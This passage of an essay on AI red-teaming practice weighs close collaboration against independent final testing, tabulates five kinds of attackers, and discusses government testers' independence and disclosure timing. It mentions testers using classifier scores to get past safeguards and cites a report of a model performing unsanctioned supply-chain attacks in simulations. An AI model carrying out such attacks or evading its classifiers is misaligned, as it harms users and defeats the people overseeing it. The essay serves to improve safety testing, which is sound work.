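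Attackers are more effective when they work closely with defenders. AISI could see the monitors' reasoning, and Anthropic showed testers its classifiers' scores as they worked, so the testers could tell whether each change had brought them closer to getting past the classifiers. But once the defenders have fixed everything an attacker found, that attacker can no longer provide an independent test. After a summer of weekly meetings, AISI knew OpenAI's safeguards extremely well and had helped to shape them.

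Information can flow in one direction only, though. A laboratory can give a testing team full documentation and ask it to report nothing until it has finished. The team then has the advantages of an insider, and the defenders can't tune the model to its attacks. European banks already separate the two stages when they hold a covert test first and a purple exercise afterwards. I would divide the attackers like this:

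| Attackers | Where they work | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker | Beside the defenders, all the time | Computation, and a defender that learns this attacker's style |
| In-house red team | Beside the defenders | Staff time, and shared assumptions about what matters |
| Government or specialist testers with deep access | Beside the defenders during development | Engineers' time, and the risk of sharing secrets |
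| Public contest | Apart, with the attacks handed over afterwards | Prize money, and uneven effort across models |
| Final testing team | Apart until it finishes, with full documentation | Delay, and new people for each major release |

A small company can't afford all five. If it could afford only two, I would choose the automated attacker, which finds many failures at low cost, and the final team, which checks whether fixing those failures was enough.

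The final team should also be free to publish an unwelcome result, and government testers can't always count on this. Officials at the US centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

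Outside testers' access to models can also change quickly. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). But the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their next models with AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). A laboratory that relies on one outside tester may have none just before a release.

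The hardest drawback to accept is the delay in reporting. If the final team finds a serious weakness on its second day and doesn't report it for six weeks, customers may be at risk the whole time. The two sides should agree beforehand which findings are serious enough to report at once. The defenders can then repair those immediately, as CAISI and OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent, but the team has to replace the attacks it has disclosed before it finishes the test.
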